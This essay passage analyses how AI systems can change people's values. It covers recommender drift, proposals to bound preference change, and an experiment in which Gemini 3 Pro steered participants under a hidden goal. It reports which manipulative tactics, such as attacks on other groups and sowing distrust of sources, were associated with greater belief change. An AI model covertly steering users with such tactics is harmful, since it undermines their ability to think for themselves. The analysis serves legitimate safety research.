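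A system that gains nothing by changing Bob's values may still change them by accident. Suppose it recommends articles that a curious but sceptical Bob would enjoy, including some entertaining pieces about conspiracies. Reading one a day may slowly convert him, and nothing in the system's objective would lead it to detect or prevent this. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's approach works best when the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it will leave it mostly intact. Carroll and colleagues point out that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's own recommender simulation suggests many real settings aren't stable in this way, and they therefore count accidental effects as influence too.

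From Bob's point of view, an accidental conversion may be as bad as a deliberate one. The distinction still has some use, because deliberate influence tends to get more effective as a system gets more capable, while accidental effects aren't aimed at the person's weak points. But removing an incentive to harm someone does not ensure that no harm happens. Designers also have to decide what counts as delicate. If all of a pupil's beliefs count, a tutor gets no credit for teaching her anything. If only her deepest values count, the system is free to work on her tastes and habits, which may in time change those values.

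### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have fixed values for a system to protect. They describe preferences as having layers: short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. All of these can change, and they form partly through interaction with other people and with tools. Even asking about a preference can help to create it. People favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes the same results in terms of survival rather than deaths, so they may not have a settled preference before they are asked.

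If that is right, no design is neutral, because every interface makes some actions easier and others harder. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to manage how a person's preferences develop, instead of trying to satisfy the preferences she has at one moment. They say this development should be coherent, based on good information, protected against manipulation, and one she endorses on reflection. It should also leave her more able to act when the future is uncertain.

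One proposal is based on control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. An autopilot keeps an aircraft close to a reference trajectory. We could try to bound manipulation in the same way, by setting a reference trajectory for someone's values and limiting how far a system may push them from it. Suppose Ada's attachment to music stands at 80 on some scale and would drift down to 74 over the next year without the assistant. With a limit of 5 points, the assistant would have to leave it between 69 and 79 at the end of the year. It could recommend new hobbies but couldn't replace her interest in music with stamp collecting in a week. This is more flexible than a complete ban on influence, and it doesn't need the agreement of every possible version of Ada.

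However, somebody has to choose the trajectory. If it is the one her values would have followed without the system, it has the same problems as the "no system" baseline. If it is the one she endorses, we have to ask when she endorses it. Kanwal and Tran themselves mention feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want, which suggests that a person's existing trajectory may deserve no special protection. They also note that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, often with good reason.

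The limit is no easier to set. If the developers measure it each year from Ada's current position, an assistant could move her 5 points a year, or 50 points in ten years, without breaking the rule. If they measure it from a trajectory fixed when she was twenty, they may hold her to a path she has good reasons to leave. The size of a change also doesn't determine whether it is good or bad. Someone recovering from an addiction may need to move much further than 5 points, while a shift of 2 points towards self-contempt could do serious damage. A limit on divergence might be useful for flagging changes, but we would still need to judge each one it flagged.

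In economics, an ordinary externality is an effect on someone outside a transaction, such as factory smoke drifting over a neighbour's garden, and we can measure the damage by asking what clean air is worth to him. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, uses the term "manipulation externality" for one agent's power to change how another's preferences form. If the factory could make its neighbour enjoy smoke, we could no longer use his preferences to measure the damage. Perrier exempts changes that come from a person's own "admissible" learning or from public information, so someone must again decide what is admissible.

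Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, also worries about systems that become very good at satisfying wants they helped to create. Ruan keeps a counterfactual baseline but changes the standard of evaluation, so that a system creates value if it adds to people's lasting capabilities to live well. By this standard, an assistant gets no credit just for making Omar glad of it, but it might if it leaves him able to write in more ways than he otherwise could, with or without its help. A system therefore can't earn credit through the simplest kind of manipulation, though people will disagree about which capabilities matter, and Ada could reasonably say that her life with the stamps has developed some of hers.

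### An experiment on manipulation

These proposals concern what a system might do, but *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with an existing one, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments had 10,101 participants, with 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements, and recorded their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic.

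About two thirds of the participants learned about it by chatting with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way. For half of these, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the others, they gave it the same kind of goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining third read flip cards instead. The cards were slanted too, so this group shows the effect of one-sided written information, not how people's views would have developed if the researchers had left them alone.

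Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high with the AI as with the cards. They counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint of the scale in the intended direction, and as strengthened if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the end of the scale on the same side.

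| Outcome, when told to manipulate | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped belief | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |

In the finance experiment, about 65% of the participants who started on the other side changed their minds after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. About 62% of those who talked to the model staked extra money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. The apparent effects on money in the policy and health experiments were small enough to be due to chance.

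These figures depend heavily on the comparison. About 59% of eligible participants in health strengthened their belief after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 49% in finance. But the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, worked almost as well as the model, while the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs. The odds ratio is therefore 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. Someone who read only the odds ratios might conclude that the model had hardly changed anyone's view on health.

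Telling the model to manipulate made it do so far more often. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its responses contained a manipulative technique with that instruction, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs about equally. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people distrust their sources were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

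A change of belief in this study isn't in itself a harm. The model pushed some participants towards the risky fund and others towards the stable one, and the researchers counted both as successes. If moving people into the risky fund made them worse off, moving them into the stable one presumably helped some of them. Some people may also have changed their minds because the model gave them a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call this measure "persuasive" efficacy. The funds and supplements were fictional, participants gave their final answers soon after the conversation, and the researchers then explained the deception. They say the study involved no real-world harm.

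They distinguish two ways manipulation can harm someone. It can lead to a bad outcome for her if it works and the change goes against her interests. They also hold that it always involves a "process harm", because it subverts her ability to think for herself. If so, Ada would suffer this harm even from a manipulator who left her better off. Someone who thinks that harm requires a worse life would call this a wrong rather than a harm. The difference matters legally because the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator applying that ban to a system that changes its users' values would have to say what the users' lives should be compared with, and which values should be used to compare them.

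### Would the user endorse it on reflection?

Developers have started to address manipulation in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that whether it is acceptable for someone to rely on Claude depends partly on whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. For manipulation, the constitution focuses more on the means of influence. It tells Claude not to bypass people's rational agency, and treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also focuses on means, and tells the assistant not to steer users towards an agenda of its own, for example by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

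Reflective endorsement is a good test when a person's values stay the same. A programmer with a deadline will probably be glad, on reflection, that the assistant wrote the code, while a student who wants to learn programming probably won't be. Both may enjoy the quick answer equally, so their approval in the moment would not show this difference. Reflective endorsement is also a better test than counting clicks, because people often click on things they wish they hadn't.

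The test helps much less when the system changes the values people use to reflect. Before the conversion, Bob would reject the conspiracy content however long he thought about it, but afterwards he might endorse it after just as much thought. We could require him to endorse it at both times, as Pettigrew does with nudges, but his earlier and later selves would also disagree about leaving him alone. If the requirement applies only to influence, it favours inaction, much as the agreement rule does.

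We could instead ask what Bob would endorse if he knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal observer would have to be omniscient, and Carroll and colleagues argue that such states of mind are out of reach in practice. Since nobody can put Bob in that state, the system would have to guess what he would endorse. If its developers had trained it on people's approval, it might guess that he would endorse whatever it is good at getting people to approve of.

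People may also reflect with the system's help. Someone who wonders whether she relies too much on her assistant might well ask it. Even an honest answer puts some considerations first, and years of daily use may have shaped her sense of what a good answer looks like. We then learn less from her endorsement than if she had talked it over with a friend or gone without the assistant for a month.

Disclosure deals with some of these cases if it comes early enough. If the agent that talks Ada out of her music over a hundred conversations revealed its plan only at the ninetieth, she might no longer mind. So a test based on what the user would mind discovering protects her best if we apply it to the whole plan and to the values she has before the plan begins. The test works less well when there is no plan, as with a recommender that changes people's values by accident.

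Asking in advance can also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, although their numbers are the same. When she has plenty of energy, Diana might tell her trainer to nudge her the next time it finds her on the couch, and to stop if she says so twice. Bob never asked anyone to make him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that people can score changes in their own values, which would let it record Diana's request. Like any prior consent, her request would permit the nudges but wouldn't show that they were good for her.
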